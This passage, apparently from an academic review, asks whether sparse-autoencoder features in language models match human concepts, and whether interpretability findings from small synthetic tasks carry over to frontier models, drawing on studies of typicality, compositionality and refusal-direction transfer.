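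Some researchers explicitly use the psychologists' definition. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) take from prototype theory the idea that a set of features determines what belongs to a concept. They wrote definitions of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, then had GPT-4o generate thousands of sentence pairs in which only one sentence expressed the concept. In one pair, the ambitious speaker says "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while the other speaker needs the followers to see something. Linear probes on the activations of open models distinguished the sentences with good accuracy. However, the labels were only "present" or "absent", so the dataset doesn't record how typical each sentence is of its concept. The probes show that something in the activations separates the sentences, but a person's grasp of ambition involves much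 more than that.

Freiesleben (2023) proposes a stricter test in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. He applies both conditions to a 2017 study of image classifiers, which matched parts of the networks to things that people had outlined in photographs. A match counted if the region where the part was active overlapped the outlined region by as little as 4%, and the best overlap among the study's examples was about 30%. The study linked up to 37 parts of one network to aeroplanes. In follow-up work, removing the matched parts reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average.

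Freiesleben's conditions amount to a reading test and an ablation, and any claim that a model has a concept should include both. He deliberately doesn't require that concepts can be combined, because he wants a definition that most people would accept. His definition is therefore easier to meet than the psychologists', but he still found the evidence that single units meet it weak.

### Three latents that are hard to classify

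Many latents track particular words. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that is active on variants of the word "short", such as "SHORT", in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists a narrower one, whose top word is the capitalised "Script", under a broader latent for "script". Such latents may be very common. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that in one autoencoder for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, single tokens activated 76% of the latents. A minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents showed more interesting semantic behaviour.

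The "short" latent meets the interpretability researcher's definition because its label is clear and probably accurate. For a psychologist, it groups strings of letters rather than short things. Its label doesn't suggest that it covers "brief" or separates short people from short circuits. The latent does support one inference. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", removing it harmed the answer far more than removing any other latent, because the autoencoder had merged the information that the word starts with S into this latent, a failure they call feature absorption. The latent therefore passes a version of Freiesleben's second condition for the word's spelling, but its role in the word's meaning is untested.

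The letter L is a harder case because, in the same model, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital. Both latents align with the direction of a linear probe they had trained to detect any token starting with L, so the probe gives one L feature and the autoencoder gives two. Chanin and colleagues do not think the split is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and a researcher may sometimes prefer them separate. A person, however, has a single concept of the letter and knows that its two shapes share a name and a place in the alphabet. To decide whether the model has an equivalent concept, a researcher would have to test whether it uses the shared direction in the same way for "lion" and "London", because counting latents cannot answer that question.

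People have no word for some features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that make the model more or less likely to choose a next token starting with a particular letter. The researchers counted a latent if at least 90% of the 100 tokens it raised most, or of the 100 it lowered most, began with the same character. They found 114 such latents in one late layer. Each can be described in a sentence, but the description concerns what the model is about to write, not the text it has read. A researcher who labels latents by reading the passages where they are active could easily miss this pattern.

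Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Image classifiers also seem to use non-human concepts, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore because shape is easier to see. These features can be reliable for classifying ordinary photographs, and they help explain why noise too faint for people to see makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Lacking a word does not in itself disqualify such a feature, since people have many concepts with no single word for them, such as things to rescue from a burning house. But if a concept is defined as anything with a description in ordinary language, the sweater texture cannot count until somebody describes it, however much the classifier relies on it. The psychologists' definition is broader here because it depends on use.

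### Why a vector could be a concept

In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, the cognitive scientists Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue that vectors are the right kind of thing to be concepts, in people as well as machines, though the hard cases might suggest otherwise. They propose that a human concept is a point in a space of perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions, and they argue that vectors can reproduce what each rival theory explains.

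Typicality is the easiest, since the vector for *robin* can lie closer to *bird* than the vector for *penguin* does. Analogies work by arithmetic: in some models, "apple" plus "cars" minus "car" lands near "apples". Combination was long the main objection, because adding the vectors for *dog*, *bites* and *man* gives the same result whoever does the biting. Piantadosi and colleagues answer it with a technique called binding, in which one multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

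$$x = v_{\text{Virginia}} \odot v_{\text{Washington}}$$

If Virginia is the vector (1, −1, 1, 1) and George Washington is (−1, −1, 1, −1), their entry-by-entry product, (−1, 1, 1, −1), can store the fact that Washington was born in Virginia. Dividing the product by Washington's vector, entry by entry, gives back (1, −1, 1, 1), the vector for Virginia. A second product, for Lyndon Johnson and Texas, can be added to the first. Dividing the sum by Johnson's vector then gives Texas plus some noise. If the vectors have thousands of random entries, the noise doesn't resemble any vector in use, so Texas is still recognisable. Methods of this kind can store lists, trees and logical formulas.

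These are good reasons to think that a vector can function as a concept, but they do not show that any particular direction in a language model does. That is harder to establish if, as Piantadosi and colleagues argue, a vector has no meaning in isolation. They compare a vector to the pair of whole numbers a computer uses to store a fraction. Only the rules for adding and multiplying pairs make one number the numerator, so someone who saw only the pair could not tell which it was. A label based on the passages where a latent is active has much the same weakness, because it leaves out what the rest of the network does with the latent.

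They also admit that two parts of their case conflict. Binding works best when vectors are random and nearly perpendicular, but typicality requires the vectors for related concepts to be close together. They suggest that people may use different projections of the same vector for different tasks, but nobody has shown how to fully integrate the two approaches.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that a scheme related to binding, in which each word is tied to its role in the sentence, can explain what the latents of sparse autoencoders are. The true concepts in its experiments are pairs such as "actor, as subject" and "see, as verb". If latents in general follow this pattern, a model could have one latent for a dog that bites and another for a dog that is bitten, and the question about capital and lowercase L would arise for every noun.

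### Whether the same features turn up twice

Shani grants that language models contain rich concept-like information but argues that the features researchers recover "fall far short of human concepts". One reason is that nothing in a model's architecture requires features to combine systematically. Another is that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random starting values share only a fraction of their latents. By contrast, two people who grow up apart will both have a concept of rivers. A list of concepts that changes with the random seed seems to describe the autoencoder as much as the model.

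*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers the best reply so far. The paper assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, that no activation combines more than $K$ features, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. It proves that the list of features is then essentially unique. No other list can describe every activation by combining fewer features at a time, and any shorter list must sometimes combine at least twice as many.

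In one informal example, a person sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree in a field, which takes two words to describe, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks work better across varied scenes.

A second theorem makes this testable by predicting that a small autoencoder will recover the most common true features, and that larger ones will keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents and found that about 70% of the latents in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger size. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents, whereas the lists of directions that an older method produced from different collections usually had none in common, and never more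 than 15%.

This considerably weakens the objection from instability, at least for common features. The tests used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for purposes such as search, so the figures may differ for models that write text. Recurrence is also only part of the psychologists' definition, so a latent for "the next word starts with S" could appear in every autoencoder and still not be a concept.

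### Category boundaries without typicality

Psychologists have results that any account of natural concepts should fit, which allows a more direct comparison. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic datasets from the 1970s, two of them Eleanor Rosch's. Together the datasets contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The team then examined more than 40 open models, from 300 million to 72 billion parameters, but no closed frontier models.

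To test category boundaries, they took each model's vector for every item, used a standard algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured how well the clusters matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that models assign to words before any processing, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that reads text but does not generate it, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

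For typicality, they measured how closely the vector for an item such as "robin" aligned with the vector for "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with people's. Most correlations were below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, while most modern text-generating models stayed below 0.15 on their unprocessed word vectors. The layers that separated the categories best were worse at ranking their members.

A model may therefore group robins with penguins, and apart from chairs, without placing robins nearer the centre of the bird category. This limits what a successful probe shows when findings from small tasks are extended to large models. A probe that separates birds from furniture needs only the boundary between them, so concluding from it that the model has a human-like concept of birds would assume the internal structure that this test failed to find.

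Shani and colleagues draw a further conclusion that is less secure. They score each grouping by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. Lower is better. The models' clusters always beat the human categories, and the researchers infer that models compress aggressively while people keep richer and less efficient concepts. But the clustering algorithm chose its groups precisely to keep items close to their centres. Human categories, which nobody chose with a model's vectors in mind, were almost bound to score worse.

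The typicality result is independent of that score but relies on one way of measuring typicality in a model. The distance between "robin" and "bird" may reflect how often the words appear together, or their grammar, as well as how birdlike robins are. A sparse autoencoder might measure typicality better, since it is supposed to separate these influences.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put each word into the sentence "This is a ...", recorded which autoencoder latents were active on the word, and measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents they share divided by the number active for either. Correlations with human typicality were close to zero for most categories. On category boundaries, the latents usually did slightly worse than the activations they came from. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest of the five Gemma 3 models tested, the best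 layer scored 0.47 with activations and 0.42 with latents. The gap was larger in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.43 against about 0.30. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, latents from some autoencoders did better than the activations.

Bolik and colleagues report a puzzling baseline in which unprocessed word vectors scored only about 0.1 on category boundaries. They call this consistent with Shani and colleagues' average of about 0.45. The two teams used different clustering algorithms and different sets of models, which may explain the gap. The comparison between latents and activations still holds within Bolik and colleagues' set-up, but it can't show that autoencoders lose typicality, because the activations contained very little of it in this form.

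### Properties that models can rate but rarely mention

A model's internal vectors might not reflect human judgements of typicality even if the model could supply that information when asked. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a similar difference with abstract concepts and, unlike the studies of internal vectors, included frontier models.

One study gave 21 models a task that psychologists had already given to people: list the properties or situations that come to mind for words such as *justice*. It sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotion, social matters, and word associations, then compared the mix for each word with the human mix. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6,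 Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all leading models in early 2026, produced more word associations and fewer emotions than people did, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The human answers in this experiment came from a study of German words, while the models received English translations, which could have lowered the correlation. A second experiment gave nearly the same result with 236 abstract words from a different study that sorted the answers differently. The best correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people, so translation is unlikely to be the explanation.

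When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 specified dimensions, such as emotion, colour and morality, the best correlation rose to 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better. The models could therefore supply much of the information when asked for it, but seldom used it as people do when listing properties freely.

The team also looked inside the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. For most dimensions, the best-matching latent had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Holding these latents at a high value in the smaller model made it list more properties of the matching kind, and the social latent produced the largest increase, 14.7%. These latents are decent candidates for concepts under Freiesleben's two conditions, although some were also active on unrelated words. Yet the models don't use them as people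 use the corresponding knowledge. Finding a human-like feature in a model is weak evidence that the model will behave like a human, because its behaviour also depends on when the rest of the network uses the feature.

### Yellow shovels

The methods so far don't test whether concepts combine, which is part of the psychologists' definition. Bolik and colleagues tested this in both synthetic data and natural phrases, so their study is one of the few direct tests of whether a result carries over from synthetic to natural data. If latents are the parts of a meaning, the latents for a combination should be the union of the latents for its parts. For example, "yellow shovel" should activate all the latents that "yellow" and "shovel" activate separately.

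In the synthetic version, the researchers built activations of 50 numbers as sums of up to 100 known, nearly perpendicular directions. Each direction represented a feature, which was present in a fifth of the activations, independently of the others. They trained sparse autoencoders on 15 million of these activations. They then presented two features separately and summed, and measured the overlap between the latents active for the sum and the union of the latents active for each feature alone. The scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. When the narrower autoencoders fell short, they mostly failed to activate expected latents and rarely activated unexpected ones.

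The result about the union also held in two more realistic versions. In the first, with 1,000 numbers and up to 5,000 features, autoencoders with far too few latents did badly, but scores rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features, and were sometimes high even before that point. The second version used true directions taken from an autoencoder trained on Gemma 3 270M, so that the geometry resembled a real model's, and the result held once the autoencoder was wide enough.

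For the natural version, they wrote 200 sequences that begin with a noun and add up to five compatible adjectives, such as colours, sizes and conditions. Each phrase went into the same short sentence, "This is a ...". They looked only at the latents active on the noun, which comes after the adjectives, so the model has already processed them when it reaches "shovel". The loss is

$$R = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

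where $F_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun alone, $F_k$ is the set active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives, and the numerator counts the latents in $F_0$ that are missing from $F_k$. If "shovel" activates 50 latents and 20 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", the loss is 40%.

The neat behaviour of the synthetic data did not carry over, and typical losses were between 20% and 60%. The first adjective usually caused the most loss, and going from one adjective to five added roughly 20 percentage points. Losses were smaller in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deep ones, even with a single adjective.

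The two settings differed in two ways. In the synthetic test, the researchers combined the concepts themselves by adding two vectors, so any failure had to come from the autoencoder. A language model computes its own activation for "yellow shovel", which need not be a sum, so the failure could lie in the autoencoder or in the assumption that the model combines meanings by addition. The autoencoders also differed. The synthetic ones were trained with a penalty on activity but no set number of active latents, while the main Gemma autoencoder had a target average of 60 to 150. The GPT-2 autoencoder allowed a fixed number, so a new latent could become active only by displacing another, and the loss of a latent there proves very little about meaning.

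A further experiment helps to separate these explanations. The researchers added random latent directions to a real activation for a noun, which makes the combination additive by design. In the early and middle layers of the Gemma models, this caused losses about as large as those caused by adjectives. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from the autoencoder, whose directions overlap and interfere with one another. But the random additions were a crude substitute for an adjective, since the researchers added up to 2,000 directions and scaled the total to the size of the original activation. The additions also didn't reproduce the way losses grow with depth. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference contributes to the losses but doesn't fully explain them.

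They also doubt that feature absorption is the main cause, because the Gemma autoencoders, whose design reduces absorption, lost latents at similar rates to the others. But only the Gemma autoencoders had this design, which weakens the argument because a difference between the models could have hidden a difference between the designs.

Counting active latents also ignores how strongly each one was active. A latent that drops from barely on to barely off counts as much as one that falls from its maximum. The researchers examined the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer and found that, in Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of them were close to zero on the noun rather than strongly negative. This is consistent with many latents slipping just under their threshold, although it doesn't show how strong they were beforehand. In Mistral 7B, nearly all such latents were strongly negative. In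 the middle layers of the Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable earlier in the computation, so the model may have used the information before it became undetectable.

The union is also a doubtful standard for human concepts. Bolik and colleagues reason that a yellow shovel is still fully a shovel, which seems right, but they had no ratings from people of how much each adjective changes the meaning. A broken shovel is no longer good for digging, so an accurate representation should drop this property. They also used a single sentence frame, which adds to the doubt. If many latents track short word sequences, as *Tokenized SAEs* suggests, then a latent for "a shovel" should switch off when "yellow" comes between the words. That would help explain why the first adjective matters most, but not why losses are greater in deep layers, where models are thought to do less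 word-by-word processing.

Model size is a smaller worry. The main figures come from a model with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the losses followed broadly the same pattern in seven other models, including a Gemma model with 27 billion.

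## The argument from small tasks to large models

In Bolik and colleagues' yellow shovels example, a result held in synthetic data but failed on natural phrases. Whether such a failure counts against synthetic tasks in general depends on what the researchers expected to carry over, because a study of a small model can support several claims about a large one, and some can be true while others are false.

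### Five claims that might carry over

Suppose a researcher finds a direction for dogs in a small model trained on generated stories, then says that a frontier model "does the same". The researcher could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Finding in the small model | Claim about the frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A direction tracks dogs | Something inside it tracks dogs too |
| Shape | Dogs have one direction, with the breeds close to it | Its dog representation has the same arrangement |
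| Algorithm | The direction makes "barked" a likelier next word | It reaches "barked" by the same steps |
| Method | A sparse autoencoder found the direction | A sparse autoencoder would find its dog feature |
| Completeness | The model stores 40 animal features and no others | It has no animal features beyond those 40 |

One well-tested direction is enough to show that such directions exist. Showing that a list of directions is complete is much harder because it means ruling out everything else, and researchers can rarely do that even for a small model unless they generated the activations themselves. An algorithm can also carry over from a small model to a large one when the list of its parts does not. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the algorithms in language models and the types of component involved tend to recur across model sizes,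 but that larger models tend to have larger circuits. The small model's circuit would therefore be an incomplete list of the parts in the large one.

When an easy task is used to test an interpretability method, as with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generated activations, failure is more informative than success. In *Pando* (2026), for example, researchers trained hidden rules, in the form of simple decision trees, into a small open model. Even so, most methods that look inside the model did no better than a baseline without that access.

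### The inference and its premises

To get from the small model to the frontier model, a researcher has to assume four things.

1. The small task shares the properties of data and architecture that caused the finding.
2. The frontier model has no easier way to do the same job.
3. The method measures the same thing in both models.
4. The label that researchers used in the synthetic data picks out the natural concept of the same name.

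Researchers usually don't know which part of a small task produced a finding, so they can't simply assume that the same cause is present in a large model. The story model may have one clean dog direction because it is small, because its stories rarely mention breeds, or because dogs always play the same role in them. Murphy's case against artificial categories was based on much the same worry. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by changing one property at a time. If the direction splits up once the stories include poodles and police dogs, then the single direction depended on the stories being more uniform than ordinary text.

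In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers trained hundreds of models on two synthetic tasks, one about parentheses and one about forming questions. They expect a similar analysis to be harder in larger models, which show less random variation between training runs and whose individual attention heads (components that gather information from other tokens) have less isolated roles.

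A small network may also settle on a solution only because it has no room for another. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that bigger language models learn narrower neurons. The blogger Zvi quotes his essay in *I Can See Everything*. One neuron Cammarata describes tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. A model with neurons that specific could handle police dogs, lapdogs and hot dogs separately, and might never need the single direction that the small model used.

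The same method can also work differently from one model to the next. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a refusal direction by the same recipe in 11 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's average activation on 128 harmful instructions, subtracted its average on 128 harmless ones, and added the result to the model's activations to see whether it would refuse harmless requests. The strength needed to make a model refuse half of them varied eightfold across models. In most models they applied the direction halfway through the layers, but in Qwen2.5-72B it worked only when applied three quarters of the way through. When they removed the direction from Gemma 2 27B, the refusals stopped but every response became repetitive, a failure that counting only refusals would have missed.

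The mismatch is worse when researchers intervene on the small model and only observe the large one. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence into three levels, from lowest to highest: associations, such as those that probes find; the effects of interventions; and what would have happened on a particular prompt if its activations had been different. They argue that interpretability papers often describe evidence from a lower level in the language of a higher one. If changing the activations produces more refusals, that doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would survive a new jailbreak. A researcher who ablates a dog direction in a small model and then only probes for one in a frontier model has evidence from an intervention in the first and only an association in the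 second, even if both results are called a "dog feature".

### Dogs, cats and a horse

The assumption about labels can fail even when the model is simple and every measurement is exact. A small model trained on stories about a world whose only animals are dogs and cats might have the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for every dog and (0.1, 0.2, −0.1) for every cat. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a researcher can describe this as a bias of (0.1, 0.2, −0.1) and a dog feature with the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6), which is present for dogs and absent for cats. But a bias of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and a cat feature with the direction (−0.8, 0, −0.6) gives the same activations. A probe for one feature is a probe for the other with the answers reversed, and steering towards "dog" is the same operation as steering away from "cat", so no experiment in this world can distinguish "dog" from "not cat".

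Suppose the model is then given a horse. If the model has a dog feature, the horse lacks it and gets (0.1, 0.2, −0.1), like a cat. If the model has a cat feature, the horse lacks that instead and gets (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), like a dog. A real model would probably also give horses their own direction, but their position along the old one would still help show which feature the model has. A frontier model has processed plenty of text about horses, so the question of which feature it has does have an answer, but the two-animal experiment gives no reason to expect one answer over the other.

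A sparse autoencoder would favour one of the descriptions, but for a poor reason, since the result would depend on how the researcher mixed the stories. If its training penalises active latents, it does better with a latent for the rarer animal. It should learn a dog latent if one story in ten is about a dog, and a cat latent if nine in ten are.

Psychology experiments with two categories have the same weakness. A volunteer who has learned only category A can get every answer right by saying "B" to everything else, so a perfect score doesn't show that they learned B. With four categories, as in Blair and Homa's study, a volunteer needs to learn at least three for a perfect score.

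Joshi and colleagues give a version that could easily arise in natural text. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that provably recovers whatever varies will recover a mixture of the two. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet. The horse in the example above serves the same purpose as the magnet. The refusal direction is similarly ambiguous, because it comes from just two groups, harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it makes models refuse, but when nobody intervenes it could still be tracking harm, or an unusual kind of request.

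Researchers have probably made this mistake with a real network. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years many took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's new reading that the neuron detects a pointed V shape. The evidence is that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face.

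### What makes two circuits the same

Even a correct label leaves it unclear what it means to say that a frontier model has "the same" circuit. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the finding that head 2 of layer 4 does some job can't carry over as it stands. The cognitive scientist Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that neuroscientists face this problem with brains, no two of which are alike, and compare them along several lines at once. He proposes five for language models:

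- *Functional*: the parts do the same job, wherever they are.
- *Positional*: they are in a similar place, either at the same layer or the same fraction of the way through.
- *Developmental*: they appear after a similar amount of training.
- *Relational*: they connect to other parts in a similar way.
- *Configurational*: they occupy a similar region or form a similar shape in the space of weights or activations.

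He tested the positional and developmental axes on one of the simplest mechanisms, attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token. He used four sizes of the open model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine copies of each size trained from different random starting values. At 16 points in training, he fed each copy ten English stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token. In every size, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The training curves of copies of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of different sizes at 0.95. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads were more specialised. The heads' position was much less consistent. Even among copies of the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some and layer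 4 in others.

This is encouraging for the scale gap, but Trott himself says the test was easy. All the models shared an architecture and training data, and a 410-million-parameter model is very small. He also measured only where the heads looked, so the study did not test the functional axis, which is whether they do the same job. In the later *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls that axis the most important and suggests testing whether knocking out each circuit changes each model's behaviour in a similar way. He adds that the list of axes is incomplete and that they are not equally important. None of the axes covers whether a method is reliable or whether it has missed anything, so they help with claims about shape and algorithms but not with claims about method or completeness.

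Trott considers the objection that if automated tools can quickly find the circuits in any new model, researchers don't need to infer anything from an old one. He replies that they would still want a theory of why models differ. A more practical reply is that somebody has to check the automated tools, and most of the settings with a known answer to check against are small or synthetic.

### Moving a direction from one model to another

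Armstrong and colleagues tested function more directly. They ran a source model and a target model on the same prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's. They then passed the source's refusal direction through the map and added the result to the target's activations. They compared the effect with that of the target's own refusal direction.

When the map was fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Adding unlabelled harmful and harmless prompts raised this to 102%, and 16 prompts of each type were enough. Random directions had at most 1% of the effect. Model size made little difference. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered a 70-billion-parameter one at 101% of full effect, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. Directions for correct answers and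 positive sentiment also transferred well once the map was fitted on suitable prompts.

Earlier attempts at this had often failed, with mapped directions doing no more than random ones, and Armstrong and colleagues explain when to expect that. A map can carry only the part of a direction that its fitting data cover. They measure this with a score,

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

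where $\delta$ is the direction in the source model, $X$ holds the source's centred activations on the fitting prompts, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the map's weights small. Multiplying by $S$ preserves whatever lies along directions in which those prompts vary a lot, and shrinks the rest. If activations had two entries and the prompts varied widely in the first and not at all in the second, the direction (1, 1) would become roughly (1, 0) and score about 0.71. Across more than 16,000 runs, the score tracked how well the directions transferred.

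Fitting a map on questions about the right subject was not enough to make it work well. The general questions included 600 from ARC, a science test, yet the map fitted on them recovered only 16% of the improvement that the correctness direction gives on ARC. That direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer, and the map was fitted on questions alone. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems carried over 2% of the refusal effect.

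This is the best evidence here that a direction found in a small model has a counterpart in a much larger one, and that the counterpart shares at least part of its function. It addresses only the difference in scale, since all 11 models learned from large amounts of ordinary text rather than a synthetic task. Fitting the map requires the target model's activations, so outsiders can't use it to study a closed frontier model. A successful transfer also doesn't settle whether a direction represents refusal or something related, such as harm, because the map could transfer either equally well.

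### Toy models or a narrow view of a real one

Researchers who don't use a toy model usually study a real language model on a narrow set of prompts, such as hundreds of sentences built from one template. The parts of a large model that handle the template probably also do other jobs, which only show up with more varied prompts, so an explanation that fits the template perfectly may be wrong about the same parts on ordinary text. The template may also be so rare in the training data that the model has no dedicated mechanism for it.

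Researchers can examine a toy model's behaviour over everything it was trained on, so their account of it is more likely to be true. They can also study general questions, such as how a network trades the number of features it stores against interference between them. The main counterargument is that a toy model often has so much spare capacity that its features never need to overlap. Its structure may then be clean because it lacks the pressure to overlap features that makes large models hard to read.

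Toy models therefore seem better for learning what networks tend to do and why. Answering a question about one large model, such as why it misbehaves on certain prompts, requires studying that model, and even then the answer probably depends on how it behaves on a much wider range of text.

### Synthetic predictions tested in real pretraining

The strongest evidence that small synthetic tasks can predict anything about large models comes from research on model design. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) first compared designs in a "synthetic playground", where models with fewer than 100 million parameters learn particular skills from generated examples. He then trained 64 models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, to see which of the playground's predictions held. The largest runs cost about $100,000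 each, and a playground run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than a real one.

Several predictions concerned *Canon layers*, a small addition that lets each token draw directly on its nearest neighbours. In the basic version, the activation $h_t$ at token $t$ becomes

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k}$$

where the $w$'s are learned lists of weights and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Others concerned *linear models*, which replace the attention of a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a running memory of fixed size. He tested three of these, called GLA, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, with GLA the simplest.

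| Prediction from the playground | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon improves transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| Canon helps GLA most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Same order |
| With Canon, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Held at every size |
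| Linear models are poor at retrieving facts from their input | Gap, less convincing | Clear gap, even at 8 billion |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models fail | Nearly all models close to guessing |

In all four settings, the worst transformer with Canon had a higher average score on 13 standard benchmarks than the best one without it. At 8 billion parameters, models with Canon needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gap between transformers and linear models on retrieval was larger. Allen-Zhu gave models five people's birth years mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, then asked for one of the years. Transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, and linear models 72% to 98%. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, no linear model got above 73.3%. The linear models matched or beat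 ordinary transformers on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal this weakness.

The difference in multi-step retrieval did not appear in real pretraining. In the simplest version of the test, three sentences give people's birth years, three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Almost every model scored near 33.3%, the score for guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. A task that no model can do can't show which model learns it faster. The playground had supplied examples of the skill throughout training, and ordinary pretraining text apparently contains too few for the finding to carry over.

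Allen-Zhu concludes that the playground is better than real pretraining at telling architectures apart. The history of Canon supports him. A carefully tuned test at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens found no clear benefit, which suggested that the synthetic result didn't carry over, but a later experiment with more tokens and better data did find one. He can't say which of the two changes revealed the gain. The same reasoning could excuse any failed prediction on the grounds that the test wasn't sensitive enough. It is convincing for Canon because the later experiment found the effect. No comparable experiment exists yet for multi-step retrieval, so that prediction is best treated as untested.

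Caution is also needed because Allen-Zhu was testing his own predictions, though the code and results are public. He lists two more predictions that he counts as confirmed. One, about texts longer than those in training, held at both scales. The other is about a component that needs less compute in linear models, and he has published neither the playground runs nor the later runs behind it. All the scores come from models straight after pretraining, whereas developers train frontier models much further.

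Allen-Zhu's results are good evidence that the causes of findings in small synthetic tasks can also operate in large-scale training, but they don't show whether an interpretability method or a label for a concept feature carries over. Accuracy on birth years means the same thing in a tiny model and a large one, and there is no dispute about whether "1987" is the right label. The Canon layers are in the large models because Allen-Zhu put them there. A concept feature has to form by itself in both models, and researchers have to find it with a method that might mislead them and then name it correctly.

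### What laboratories report about their own models

Developers can avoid part of the inference from small tasks by looking inside the frontier model directly. Anthropic has made the most detailed claims. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, the company's Jacobian Lens identifies a small set of patterns in Claude, each linked to a word or concept that the model need not write. When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. When the researchers suppressed all these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but could no longer make multi-step inferences, write summaries or compose rhymes.

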